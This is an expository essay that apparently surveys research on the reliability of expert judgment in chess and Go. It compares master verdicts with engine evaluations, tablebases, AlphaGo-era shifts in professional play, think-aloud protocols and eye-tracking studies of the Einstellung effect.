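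Guid's example is the ending of king and rook against king, which is an easy win. One version of the engine Rybka gave every winning position in this ending the same score, 4.92, whenever it searched four or more plies ahead (a ply is a move by one side). The engine then had no basis for choosing among winning moves. In games that started from 100 positions where checkmate takes 16 moves, it failed several times to give checkmate within the 50 moves that the rules allow. When it searched only two plies ahead, its scores rose as checkmate came nearer, and it won every game.

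A useful engine score must therefore grow as a win comes closer, and a deeper search reaches positions closer to the end of the game. Guid tested this on more than 40,000 positions from World Championship matches, which the engines Crafty and Rybka searched to every depth from 2 to 12 plies. In positions where one side was clearly winning, the scores moved further from 0 as the search went deeper. In positions that Rybka scored within about half a pawn of equality, they moved towards 0. Scores thus drift towards the final result as the search deepens, so a position's score depends on the search depth.

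Part of the growth in scores for winning positions comes from Guid's method of sorting positions by their score at the deepest search. The top group therefore includes some that the last search happened to rate unusually high, and their earlier scores will tend to be lower. But the rook ending supports the main argument without relying on statistics.

Engines also differ from one another. Guid and Bratko's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* gives the scores of ten engine versions for one position from a 1914 game between Lasker and Capablanca. All ten searched 12 plies, and their scores ranged from −0.35 to +0.20, so they disagreed about which side stood better. The same score also means different things in different engines. Guid compared scores with the results of the World Championship games and found that White's chance of winning rose with both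 Crafty's and Rybka's scores, but at different rates. Gomboc, Buro and Marsland, in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance*, argue that an engine's scores rank positions but that the differences between scores have no fixed meaning.

This affects the five-second study, because each of the seven verdicts covers a range of Fritz's evaluation scores. The article gives neither the depth of Fritz's search nor the cut-offs between verdicts. A deeper search would probably have moved some positions from "clear advantage" to "decisive advantage", and a player who had matched the old verdict would then be off by one step. The average error of 1.17 steps was measured against one engine with one set of cut-offs.

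The ranking of the groups is probably much more robust. Guid and Bratko scored the moves of fourteen world champions by how far, on average, they fell short of the engine's preferred move. The shortfall changed with the engine and search depth, but the order of players with clearly different scores hardly changed. Capablanca came out best and Steinitz worst with both Crafty and Rybka 3, although Crafty's rating was only about 2620. Closer pairs could change places, as Karpov and Kasparov did. Fritz is therefore good enough to show that world-class players judge better than candidate masters, but not to measure exactly how wrong either group is.

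### Positions that are equal only for engines

Modern engines are much stronger than Fritz 12 and search deeper, but an evaluation that predicts engine play better can still predict human play poorly. Park (2026) tested this in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* with games from the online chess site Lichess. Park selected common opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored within 0.10 of zero at depth 28 and whose scores had been reasonably stable over the last few depths. Players reached these 1,661 positions about 16 million times in the October 2025 games that Park analysed.

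Park then calculated White's expected score in each game from the players' ratings and the time control. A position's skew is the actual result minus the expected result, averaged over all games that reached the position. If White is expected to score 51.5% from a position but scores 54%, the skew is +0.025.

Small differences of this kind could easily be due to chance, so Park divided the player accounts at random into two groups, used only games between members of the same group, and measured every skew once in each group. Park also subtracted the average skew of each opening, so that an opening that generally suits White could not produce the result. The slope relating the two groups' skews would be near 0 if the skews were due to chance and near 1 if they carried over in full. It was 0.69. Park then shuffled the positions within each opening a thousand times, and no shuffle produced a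 slope close to that.

Measurement noise pulls the slope below 1. For the 150 most popular positions, which have the least noise, the slope was 0.94. The skews from October 2025 also predicted those from June 2026, even in games between accounts absent from the October data.

The typical skew is about two percentage points, and roughly as many positions favour Black as White. In 71 positions the skew was at least five points in the same direction in both groups, which is about the effect of a 50-point rating advantage. Some of these are sharp gambits, where one side has to find difficult moves, but others are quiet positions with no apparent tactics. Differences in Stockfish's evaluation within the 0.10 band explained only about 2% of the variation in skew between positions of the same opening. A second engine, lc0, also scored all but one of the 1,661 positions as near equal, so the result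 is not specific to Stockfish.

Thinking times are consistent with this. In the positions with large skews, players on the worse-scoring side took 4.2 seconds over their next move, while players on the better-scoring side took 2.5 seconds. In similar positions with little skew, players took 3.2 seconds. The worse-scoring side may be harder to play, but players on the better-scoring side also moved faster than normal, as people do when they have prepared an opening at home. Park cannot tell these explanations apart because players choose their own openings, but an experiment that assigned players to positions at random could.

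### Two kinds of forecast

Stockfish's score predicts the result of a game between engines, while a strong player who calls White slightly better is usually predicting how a game between people would go. Commentators make the same distinction when they call a position drawn but not balanced, because one side must find a series of hard moves to hold the draw while the other risks nothing.

When a master's verdict differs from the engine's, the master may therefore have misjudged the position, or may be right about how people will fare in it. Park's results suggest that the second is uncommon. In positions that the engine scores as equal, the typical skew in human results is only two points, and just 71 of 1,661 positions (about 4%) have a reliable skew of five points or more. A master who sees a clear advantage in such a position is usually wrong about human results too. Most of the error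 that Chassy and colleagues measured in the five-second study is therefore probably misjudgment, not a result of using the engine as the reference.

A difference of one step is harder to interpret. Park found that White's results improved by about 0.0005 points per game for each hundredth on Stockfish's scale. If that rate held further from zero, which is a rough assumption, a skew of five points would match a Stockfish score of about 0.9. A master who called such a position better for White could forecast human games well and still be marked wrong.

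Park's evidence comes from openings, mostly in fast games between players of ordinary strength. The skews may be larger or smaller in the middle game or between masters. Researchers could test masters' judgments more fairly by scoring them against the results of human games from the same positions, corrected for rating as Park did. This requires positions that many people have reached, which in practice means openings. For a middle-game position that has occurred only once, the engine's forecast is usually the only reference.

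## Cases where expert consensus was tested and overturned

Tablebases give the exact result of chess endings with few pieces, so they can settle whether an expert verdict is correct. When a master and an engine disagree about a middlegame, there is always some doubt about which is wrong. Programmers began computing tablebases around 1970, and by the mid-1980s their results had contradicted verdicts that endgame books had repeated for generations.

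### Two bishops against a knight

In one of these endings White has a king and two bishops against a king and a knight. White wins by capturing the knight, because two bishops can force checkmate against a lone king. In *Chess Studies* (1851), Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defence for Black with the king and knight close together near a corner. They wrote, without giving analysis, that White usually wins but not if Black can reach a position like this. *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983), an article in the endgame specialists' magazine *EG*, reports that every authority since 1851 had agreed with them.

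John Roycroft, the magazine's editor, had come closest to refuting the verdict. In a 1972 book he showed that White can drive Black out of the corner, but he could not tell whether Black can then set up the same defence in another corner, though it looked as if Black could. In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, asked Roycroft which five-piece ending to analyse by computer, and Roycroft immediately chose this one.

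Thompson's database showed that White wins from the Kling and Horwitz position, and from almost every other position apart from some quick draws. The longest win takes 66 moves. Roycroft compared ten lines of best play and found five phases:

1. White spends 11 or 12 moves freeing two badly placed bishops.
2. Over the next 14 or 15 moves, Black heads for a corner and sets up the Kling and Horwitz defence.
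3. White forces Black out of it.
4. For about 23 moves Black tries to set up the defence again, and White prevents it every time.
5. In the last dozen moves Black loses the knight.

No book contained the fourth phase, and Roycroft found some of White's moves in it slow and mysterious. The experts were right that Black can reach the defence, but they wrongly assumed that Black could hold it or get back to it.

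Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so a 66-move win may not count in a real game. For a time FIDE, the world chess federation, allowed 75 moves in six endings, including this one. But the old verdict is wrong even under the fifty-move rule, because White needs about 45 moves to win from the Kling and Horwitz position, which Black reaches at move 21 of the longest line.

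### Why the database is ground truth

*Play Chess with God* (Cox, 2008) explains that the computation was possible because a few pieces can produce far fewer distinct positions than move sequences, and the computer needs to examine each position only once. Two bishops against a knight can produce roughly 26 million positions with White to move, if rotated or mirrored boards count as the same, as they do for larger endings in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* (Stiller, 1996).

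The program works backward from checkmate by undoing moves. It finds the positions where Black can still escape by undoing one Black move, in every possible way, from each position with White to move that it has not yet marked as a win. Every other position with Black to move is lost, apart from stalemates. The program then undoes one White move from each lost position, marks the resulting positions as wins, and repeats both steps until it finds no new wins.

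A capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, so the program has to solve the smaller endings first.

The procedure covers every legal move by both sides and uses no piece values or opinions about good positions. When it finishes, it has marked every position from which White can force a win, and Black can avoid losing from all the others. The only remaining doubt is whether the program has a bug. Roycroft found this demonstration convincing but warned readers in 1983 not to trust computers blindly in unexplored territory. Stiller cites two independent computer analyses that refuted Kling and Horwitz.

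### Other verdicts that the computer checked

The two bishops were not an isolated case. Stiller's history of endgame analysis includes two more mistaken verdicts and one that a computer confirmed.

| Ending | Verdict in the literature | Computed result |
|---|---|---|
| Two bishops against knight | Drawn if Black reaches the 1851 defence | White wins, in up to 66 moves |
| Queen against two bishops | Generally drawn (Salvio 1634, Lolli 1763) | White wins, in up to 71 moves |
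| Rook and bishop against two knights | Drawn (most standard works) | White wins, in up to 223 moves |
| Rook and bishop against rook | Some wins take more than fifty moves (Crosskill 1864) | Confirmed |

Experts also mistook some drawn positions for wins. The grandmaster John Nunn pointed out in 2005 that if the defending king is well placed, a queen with g- and h-pawns usually only draws against a lone queen, although theory had considered the two extra pawns enough to win.

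The third ending in the table had one dissenter, Friedrich Amelung, who edited a chess column in Riga. He argued in the 1900s that the two knights have no defence. Amelung died in 1909, and part of his work appeared in a newspaper supplement that later writers hardly knew. Max Euwe, a mathematician and former world champion, wrote in 1940 that Amelung's view seemed untrue. Roycroft's 1972 book listed the ending as a known draw, but Stiller's program showed that Amelung was right.

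These cases show that agreement among many experts can provide very little evidence. If each author takes the verdict from an earlier book, ten books contain one judgment, and in 1851 that judgment was given without analysis. The same applies to players who label positions for researchers, unless each worked out the answers separately. We can't use these cases to estimate how often endgame books are wrong, because surprising results attract more attention than confirmations.

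### Learning from the database

Thompson's results corrected the books, but according to Stiller people found the winning procedures quite difficult to understand. The length of the wins and the lack of earlier theory are probably part of the reason. The longest win with rook against knight takes only 27 moves, and players have analysed that ending since at least the ninth century. The two bishops may need 66 moves, and about 23 of them were not covered in any book. Experts can be right about long wins without a computer, as Crosskill was in 1864.

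A database also contains moves without reasons, so players cannot always learn a usable concept from its correct answers. Cox quotes the chess writer Tim Krabbé on a 262-move win with rook and knight against two knights, which Krabbé thought a grandmaster would understand no better than a beginner. Researchers have since derived a teachable method from a tablebase, but for a simpler ending, bishop and knight against a lone king.

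### Opening judgments that Go professionals gave up

Nobody can compute a database for Go on a full board, but programs now play better than any professional. DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first to beat a world champion, defeating Lee Sedol in March 2016. More recently, Shin Jinseo, the top human player, played the program KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move at the start. He lost the first game and won the next two, as Lantz recounts in *go lives*.

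AlphaGo's moves soon raised doubts about some firm professional opinions, including one about the shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it down. According to *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), professionals considered a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge bad play. AlphaGo played one as move 37 of its second game against Lee, and estimated the chance that a professional would choose it at about one in ten thousand. Within months, professionals were trying early fifth-line moves.

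The best-documented change is the early invasion at the 3-3 point, three lines from both edges of a corner. Many games begin with a stone on the 4-4 point, and an opponent who plays at 3-3, diagonally beneath it, can take the corner territory. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) explains why professionals disliked doing this early. In the textbook sequence, the invader secures the corner with some extra exchanges, and the other player gets a strong wall facing the rest of the board. AlphaGo left out those exchanges, which made the corner slightly less secure. But the invader still had two ways to settle it later, and the wall gave the opponent only moderate influence.

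The professionals may therefore have been right about the sequence in their textbooks. Their mistake was to treat it as the natural way to play the invasion, and so to judge the move by that sequence. An expert's judgment of a position usually depends on such assumptions about what happens next, and experts who share an assumption will agree without noticing that they have made it.

By April 2017 at least one professional had tried the new invasion in an official game. In May the Chinese champion Ke Jie played it against AlphaGo on the seventh move, and viewers in the commentary room gasped, according to *the alpha and omega of go* (The World of Chinese, 2017).

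Baker and Fan give a similar example from a complex corner sequence called the Magic Sword. AlphaGo often took territory and let its opponent build a powerful wall, which most players would have refused to do. It then approached the wall in a way that made the wall less valuable than it looked. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top professionals, later won a tournament game with this line.

### How a shared opinion spreads

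Game records also show how Go professionals come to share an opinion. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. One opening move became increasingly popular in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and players who used it won a respectable share of their games. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, called it poor compared with the alternatives. The move disappeared from professional play soon afterwards.

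Go Seigen may have been right. But after 1996 players had stopped testing the move, so its absence from professional games was no longer independent evidence against it. Beheim also cites earlier work showing that professionals choose moves partly for their popularity, even after allowing for how well the moves perform.

### How much the moves improved

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to estimate the chance of winning after its own preferred move and after the professional's move, then subtracted the difference in percentage points from 100. If KataGo's move led to a 55% chance and the professional's to 52%, the professional's move scored 97. The study covered only the first 60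 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from programs.

The scores changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Ordinary moves scored about 0.60 points higher after strong programs arrived. Shin and colleagues also looked at the first new move in each game, meaning the first that made the sequence of moves differ from every earlier game in the collection. These moves scored 0.61 points lower than ordinary ones before AlphaGo and only 0.09 points lower afterwards, so they improved by about 1.1 points in total.

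A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so by KataGo's estimates a gain of 0.6 percentage points per move would raise the chance of winning by about 18 points against an opponent who had not improved.

Professionals seem to have learned something more general than a memorised list of the programs' moves. The improvement remained when Shin and colleagues left out every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. It also appeared between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games no longer match any earlier game by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred move.

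One weakness of the study is that a program supplies the scores. Professionals who train with programs like KataGo may pick up mistakes as well as strengths from them, and both would count as improvement. Leaving out the matching moves does not solve this, because KataGo still scores the rest. Some of the programs' moves also remain hard to learn. *The Extraction of Go AI-Specific Moves that Differ From Human Sences* (2022) proposes a way to find moves that a program rates highly but that people find hard to choose.

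Beheim found only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in opening moves after strong programs arrived. This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' findings because Beheim's analysis of openings covers only the first two moves, and professionals can begin a game as before and still invade at the 3-3 point a few moves later. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) cites Beheim's result to caution against inferring lasting change from an early burst of novelty, and notes that openings had been growing less diverse since the early 1980s.

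Professional style has also changed beyond the opening. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured "tension", or how strongly the unsettled groups and areas on the board depend on one another. They placed a stone at random and recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would own each part of the board changed, counting areas as linked if their forecasts tended to change together. In about 150 professional games for each four-year period, tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019, and then settled at a higher level than before.

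The rise in tension began years before AlphaGo, around the time earlier Go programs were improving, so AlphaGo cannot be the whole cause. Higher tension does not by itself mean better play, since beginners' games have even more of it. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that professionals used to simplify positions too early and have learned to leave more unresolved. This fits the rise in move quality, but the tension measure alone cannot show that the older professionals were wrong to simplify.

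### Why a Go program proves less than a tablebase

A tablebase result accounts for every legal continuation. KataGo's evaluation comes from a neural network and a search of a small fraction of continuations, and a longer search can change it.

Even a very strong Go program can be far from a final answer on a small board. According to the page that publishes KataGo's opening books, the 7×7 books are possibly close to optimal, but 9×9 is much harder. An update in February 2026 enlarged the 9×9 books by about 70% and corrected various blind spots. KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* notes that an older book from another program, CrazyStone, has many of the same main lines but differs at many points. A full board has 361 points, compared with 81 on a 9×9 board, so similar errors are very likely in full-board openings.

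A program that beats every professional judges positions better than they do on average, but it can still be wrong about a particular position. A large difference between its evaluation and a professional's is therefore much stronger evidence of a human mistake than a small one. If KataGo rates one opening move half a percentage point higher in win rate than another, a deeper search may reverse the order.

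Agreement between programs and professionals has also become harder to interpret. The 2016 version of AlphaGo learned first from human games, so it may have learned some standard corner sequences from the players whose judgment it was supposed to be a test of. Later programs learned without human games, and for a short time their agreement with professionals was good independent evidence that the professionals were right. Now that professionals train with these programs, agreement can result from players copying the program.

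## Comparing what experts say with what they choose

Go professionals said they avoided the early 3-3 invasion because it gave the opponent a strong wall. That was true of the textbook sequence, but it led them to reject a good move. The reasons experts give may be wrong, and even correct reasons may have little to do with how they chose. Researchers have looked for both problems by comparing what players say with their moves, their eye movements and an engine's evaluations.

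### When to trust a player who thinks aloud

In a think-aloud study, a player says whatever comes to mind while choosing a move, and the transcript is called a protocol. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon explain in *Protocol Analysis* when to trust one. People can report what is in their short-term memory because putting it into words takes little extra work. Talking may slow them down but should not otherwise change their thinking. Reports are less trustworthy when the researcher asks for something the person was not attending to, such as a reason or a general strategy, because the person then has to work out an answer, which may be a guess. Reports given immediately after a task are the next best, since some of the content is still in memory.

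*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, presents the best-known evidence against people's explanations of their own choices. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left, and said they had chosen for quality. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behaviour often rely on a common-sense theory of what would be a good reason. Outsiders who only heard the situation described tended to give the same reasons.

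The two views conflict less than they seem to. The shoppers had probably never attended to the position of the stockings, so Ericsson and Simon would not expect them to report it. A chess player who says "if my knight goes there, the pawn attacks it" is reporting a thought as it occurs. Nisbett and Wilson's doubts apply to reasons such as "I prefer White because of the two bishops", which are common in game annotations.

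Asking for reasons can also change the judgment itself. Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked college students to rank brands of jam, and those who had to explain their preferences agreed less with expert tasters than those who didn't. A master who has to justify a judgment might likewise give too much weight to features that have names, though masters may be less susceptible than the students were.

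### False, incomplete and irrelevant explanations

Suppose a master puts a knight on a central square and explains that no pawn can drive it away. This explanation can mislead a researcher in several ways, and detecting each one requires a different test.

| The explanation is | What is going on | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| False | An enemy pawn can attack the square | Check the board or ask an engine |
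| True but incomplete | The knight is safe, but the master also wanted to block a pawn and would not have played the move otherwise | Give the explanation to other players and see whether they choose the same moves |
| True but not the cause | The knight is safe, but the master played the move because it is usual in this opening | Change the position so that a pawn can attack the square, and see whether the master still plays the move |

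A player's explanation for a move is hardest to recognize as mistaken when everything the player says about the position is true but isn't what caused the choice. Engines can't reveal the mistake, and neither can other experts, who may well agree with the explanation.

### What de Groot's players said

De Groot's protocols consist largely of moves and replies. He divided the thinking into phases in which the player first gets an overview of the position, then explores possible moves, investigates the promising ones more closely, and finally looks for proof that the preferred move is best. Players often returned to a move they had dropped and searched it further, which he called progressive deepening.

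De Groot's protocols did not reveal what made the best players better. Grandmasters mentioned about as many moves as candidate masters but found better ones, and found them sooner (Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues, 2022, *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity*). Part of the difference therefore lies in which moves come to mind, and a player who reports that a move came to mind has not explained why it did. Critics have also objected to de Groot's small sample, choice of players and statistics.

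Players seldom voice an evaluation in protocols unless someone asks for it, an observation that *Chess Masters’ Hypothesis Testing* (Cowley and Byrne, 2004) attributes to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. This fits Chassy and colleagues' remark that very strong players seldom work through the manuals' criteria. However, the silence has two possible explanations. Players may recognise a position as good without weighing its features separately, so only the result reaches short-term memory, or they may weigh the features too quickly to mention them.

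### Looking for a better move while watching the old one

In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) showed that strong chess players can be wrong about what they are doing while they do it. They studied the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar idea keeps people from finding a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. To get 100 units with jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3, for example, one fills the largest, then pours off 21 once and 3 twice. After several puzzles with the same method, most people used it again where a quicker one existed, and many declared a puzzle insoluble when only the quicker method worked.

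The chess version used a position in which White can force checkmate in two ways. One takes five moves and ends in a smothered mate, a pattern all good players know, in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The other takes three moves but is less familiar. The researchers asked players to find the shortest win while thinking aloud. Everyone quickly found the smothered mate and then said they were looking for something shorter.

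Players who failed to find the shorter mate saw a second version. The only change was the position of one black bishop, which now guarded the square the knight needed and so prevented the smothered mate. All of these players then found the three-move mate. Weaker players saw only the second version. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, give the percentage of each group that found the three-move mate. They measure strength in standard deviations above an average rating of 1500, with each standard deviation equal to 200 points.

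| Group | Strength | Both mates possible | Only the three-move mate possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | +5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | +4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | +3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | +2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | +1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | average | not tested | 0% |

With the smothered mate on the board, each strong group did about as well as players three standard deviations, or 600 rating points, weaker did without it. A player with a 600-point advantage would normally score about 97% against the weaker player. The 600-point estimate is rough because the groups were probably small, since 63% and 13% are what five and one out of eight players would give. But the effect is clearly large, because moving one bishop took the Candidate Masters from 0% to 100%.

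The researchers then tracked the eyes of two new groups of Candidate Masters, one for each version. They compared how long players looked at squares that mattered only for the smothered mate and at squares that mattered only for the shorter one. Players with both mates available kept looking at the smothered-mate squares throughout, including when they said they were searching for an alternative. None of them found the shorter mate, while everyone in the other group did. Players in that second group at first divided their attention evenly, then concentrated on the key squares shortly before announcing the solution.

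The players were presumably honest, and they reported their intentions accurately, but they were wrong about where their attention was. Ericsson and Simon's argument does not apply to a statement like "I am looking for something else", even though the players made it while thinking, because it describes the thinking instead of reporting its content. A protocol is thus better evidence of which moves a player considered than of how thoroughly they considered the alternatives.

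The effect persisted when the familiar mate was no longer possible. Players who started with the second version solved it in 37 seconds on average, while equally strong players who had first tried the original took 78 seconds.

### When the familiar move is bad

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, repeated the eye-tracking experiment with 17 experts (average rating 2223) and 17 unrated club players. In each of four problems, a corner of the board looked set up for a well-known checkmate that did not quite work, and the best move was elsewhere. The familiar-looking move was still good for White in one problem and a blunder in the other three. Players had up to three minutes to choose.

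When the familiar move was good but not the best, 8 of the 17 experts and 8 of the 17 club players chose it. These players kept looking at the corner where it was, while the experts who found the better move gradually looked away. When the familiar move was a blunder, no expert played it and most club players avoided it. A familiar idea therefore seems most likely to keep players from finding a better move when it is itself good. Only one problem in the comparison had a good familiar move, so other differences between the problems may have contributed.

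The study also shows how eye movements can be misread. Experts who chose the better move made frequent, brief glances back at the corner, and some explained afterwards that they were planning to bring a knight there. If we measured only total looking time, we would wrongly conclude that they had failed to let go of the familiar idea. In the 2008 experiment, though, none of the Candidate Masters with both mates available found the better solution, so planning that solution cannot explain their eye movements.

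Sheridan and Reingold's interviews with the players afterwards contain two of the faults described above. Of the eight experts who played the good but inferior move, two had not ruled out checkmate, so their explanation was false. The other six correctly thought that the move improved White's position, for instance by giving the queen more mobility. But most players reported considering that move first, and experts' eyes reached the corner in 0.4 seconds on average, which suggests that the resemblance to a checkmate attracted them. They may have thought of the move because of that resemblance and kept it because it improved White's position.

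The interviews may have led players to reconstruct their thoughts rather than remember them, because players saw the problems again, with a line drawn around the corner, and had to recall what they had thought about it. Ericsson and Simon would trust such a report less than words spoken during the task.

### How well masters judge their own analysis

Cowley and Byrne tested whether players know when the lines they calculate end well. They asked 20 Irish players to think aloud for up to three minutes over each position. They then compared five of the strongest (a grandmaster, two international masters and two FIDE masters) with five experienced club players, chosen at random from a group rated about 1500 on average. They analysed three middle-game positions with equal chances. Because players rarely voice evaluations, the experimenter read each line back after the problem and asked whether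 it ended well, badly or neutrally for the player. They then used the engine Fritz 8 to evaluate the final position of each line.

Only half of the 218 lines could be scored. In 25% of all the lines the player skipped an essential move, in 19% the first move was missing, and 6% made no sense to the researchers. Players had presumably seen many of the missing moves but not mentioned them. So even a protocol recorded under good conditions is an incomplete account of a calculation, which is easier to put into words than a positional judgment.

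The table shows the average number of complete lines per player.

| Player's evaluation compared with Fritz 8's | Masters | Club players |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Too optimistic | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Too pessimistic | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Share that matched | 56% | 28% |

Picking one of the three verdicts at random would match the engine about a third of the time, so the club players did no better than guessing. The masters did clearly better, but they still misjudged nearly half of their own lines, and their errors were more often optimistic than pessimistic. The masters also chose much better moves. By Fritz's scores, their chosen moves left them 0.31 pawns ahead on average, while the club players' moves left them 1.2 pawns behind.

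Cowley and Byrne mainly wanted to know whether masters can refute their own ideas. Masters correctly judged an average of 3.2 lines to end badly for themselves, compared with 1.2 for club players. The reported p-value of 0.039 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. With five players in each group, the result is only suggestive. The experimenter also asked players for their evaluations, so some may have formed an opinion only when asked.

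### Knowledge in words and strength at the board

Strong players explain chess better than weak ones, so experts' words have some connection to their skill. H. Dennis Pfau and Martin Murphy found in 1988 that stronger players had better verbal skills in chess. According to Scheible and Schütze (2014), in *Picking the Amateur's Mind*, Pfau and Murphy measured these skills by having experts judge the quality of what the players wrote.

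The Amsterdam Chess Test, which Han van der Maas and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers introduced in *A psychometric analysis of chess expertise* (2005), measures both what players can state about chess and what the same players can do. Players choose moves, predict moves, recall positions, and answer questionnaires on their motivation and their verbal knowledge of chess. The researchers checked each task against Elo ratings.

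Scheible and Schütze predicted players' strength from the wording of their annotations alone. They collected 182 games that 130 chess.com members had annotated themselves, with an average of 114 words per game. A program trained on the wording sorted the writers into a stronger and a weaker half. It scored 75% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with about 50% for random guessing. When the program instead ranked all the players, its ranking correlated moderately with their ratings (0.40).

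Some of the words that most helped the program tell stronger players from weaker ones had little to do with insight into the game. Weaker players tended to call the opponent "he" and narrate the game in the past tense, while stronger players wrote "White" and "Black" and gave more variations. The program may therefore have partly recognised people who had read many chess books and picked up their style.

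Studies of this kind show that verbal knowledge grows with skill. They do not show that it produces the skill, because someone who studies chess for years learns both the vocabulary and the patterns. One player rated 974 annotated a queen move with "I don't remember why I made this move." This admission is useful because a player who has forgotten the reason could just as easily write a plausible one.

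### Do textbook guidelines predict moves?

Another approach is to leave out players' explanations, program the advice they learn from, and test whether it predicts their moves. Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) did this for openings in *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*. They coded eight basic strategies from a textbook, including control of the centre, rapid development, castling and caution with early queen moves. They added three advanced strategies (defending, attacking and pinning, and trading) and five counters for how often each type of piece has moved. The program received information about how a move changed the state of these strategies, but not the board itself.

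Skidanov and colleagues trained simple statistical models on 5,000 Lichess games between players rated 1200 to 1600, whom they expected to play more "by the book" than beginners or experts. The models classified legal moves as played or not played, and were right about 80% to 84% of the time. They compare this with 47% to 53% for Maia, a neural network trained on millions of games to predict human moves.

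The comparison is probably between two different tasks. Skidanov and colleagues balanced their data to make played and unplayed moves equally common, so random guessing would be right half the time. If Maia's figures came from the same test, a network built to predict human moves would be doing no better than chance. The figures much more likely show how often Maia's first choice among all legal moves was the move played, which is a far harder task.

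Picking the played move out of all the legal ones is much harder than judging whether a single move was played. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a position has 30 legal moves and the model is right 82% of the time about played and unplayed moves alike. It would usually recognise the move the player chose, but it would also mark about 5 of the 29 others as played. Only about one in seven of the moves it marked would be the one the player chose.

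Skidanov and colleagues also tried to predict how likely players were to choose each move, which is closer to what a player decides, but they could not match Maia. A small neural network using the same guidelines was off by 13 to 16 percentage points on average, and a simple weighted sum by 23 to 25. The guidelines thus seem to combine in ways that a fixed weight for each does not capture. The advanced strategies improved the yes-or-no predictions by two points at most and sometimes made them worse.

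The guidelines accurately describe many of the moves ordinary players make, but they are incomplete and may not be the cause of those moves. For example, a player who has memorised the first eight moves of an opening will develop pieces and control the centre without thinking about either, because the people who worked out the opening valued those things. The study left out masters, so it provides no evidence about their moves.

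### Dreyfus against Montero and Evans

Philosophers disagree over whether expert intuition involves reasons. Hubert Dreyfus used chess as a main example of expertise without reasons. In his view, merely competent players analyse and deliberate, while experts usually see what to do and do it. He accepted that grandmasters also calculate, but held that their calculation rests on a kind of perception that is not based on reasons.

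Barbara Montero, a philosopher, and Cory Evans, a strong speed chess player, reply that even intuitive chess moves are rational, in the sense that players can justify them. A master who sees at once that a bishop is bad has applied a concept and can say what is wrong with the bishop.

Both sides appeal to fast play, where players have little time to think of reasons. Gobet and Simon thought Garry Kasparov lost little by playing several opponents at once, when his rating fell from about 2750 to 2646. Frenk van Harreveld and colleagues called that drop significant, since it would have taken the world's best player to around 60th place. In *Chess and the conscious mind*, Montero (2018) argues that players deliberate consciously even in games with one minute per player. The argument relies on two small studies, theoretical considerations and players' own reports, whose reliability is in question.

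The five-second judgments can also be interpreted in two ways. Chassy and colleagues take them to support holistic intuition, which fits Dreyfus's view. But Montero and Evans could answer that the players recognised a weak pawn or an exposed king, and that these are concepts.

Much of the disagreement depends on what it means to have a reason. If being able to justify a move is enough, Montero and Evans are largely right, because masters can nearly always do so. Dreyfus would not be persuaded by a justification that played no part in the choice. The six experts who said that the familiar move improved White's position had a sound justification, but they may have thought of it only after the move came to mind.

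In the experiments, reasons play a clearer part in rejecting moves than in suggesting them. Most players in Sheridan and Reingold's study considered the familiar move first, good or not. When it was a blunder, the experts examined it, saw that Black was defending well, and rejected it every time. The masters in Cowley and Byrne's study likewise found replies that spoiled their own plans. Dreyfus's account better fits how the first idea arises, and Montero and Evans's better fits what a master does next. *Concepts without intuition lose the game* (2011), a commentary on the debate, similarly argues that both views are too extreme and that expertise combines intuition with deliberate search.

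These experiments mostly concern moves, and players can usually find the refutation of a bad move but seldom that of a wrong positional verdict. If a master says White is better because Black has a bad bishop, the most direct test is to free the bishop, change as little else as possible, and ask again. If the verdict stays the same, the bishop was not the reason for it.

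## Turning one concept into rules

To test whether a bad bishop is the reason for a master's verdict, a researcher must first know which bishops are bad. Most players would say this is easy, and the grandmaster Alex Colovic writes in *Bad Bishops* that "we all know a bad bishop when we see one." A group at the University of Ljubljana tried to turn that knowledge into rules a computer could apply, and published a detailed account.

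The group wanted software that comments on chess games. An engine may put White 1.70 ahead, but that number doesn't show a beginner why White is better. A useful explanation might be that Black has a bad bishop, as Možina (2009) writes in *Argument Based Machine Learning*. The software also had to be cautious, because the group considered a false comment worse than no comment.

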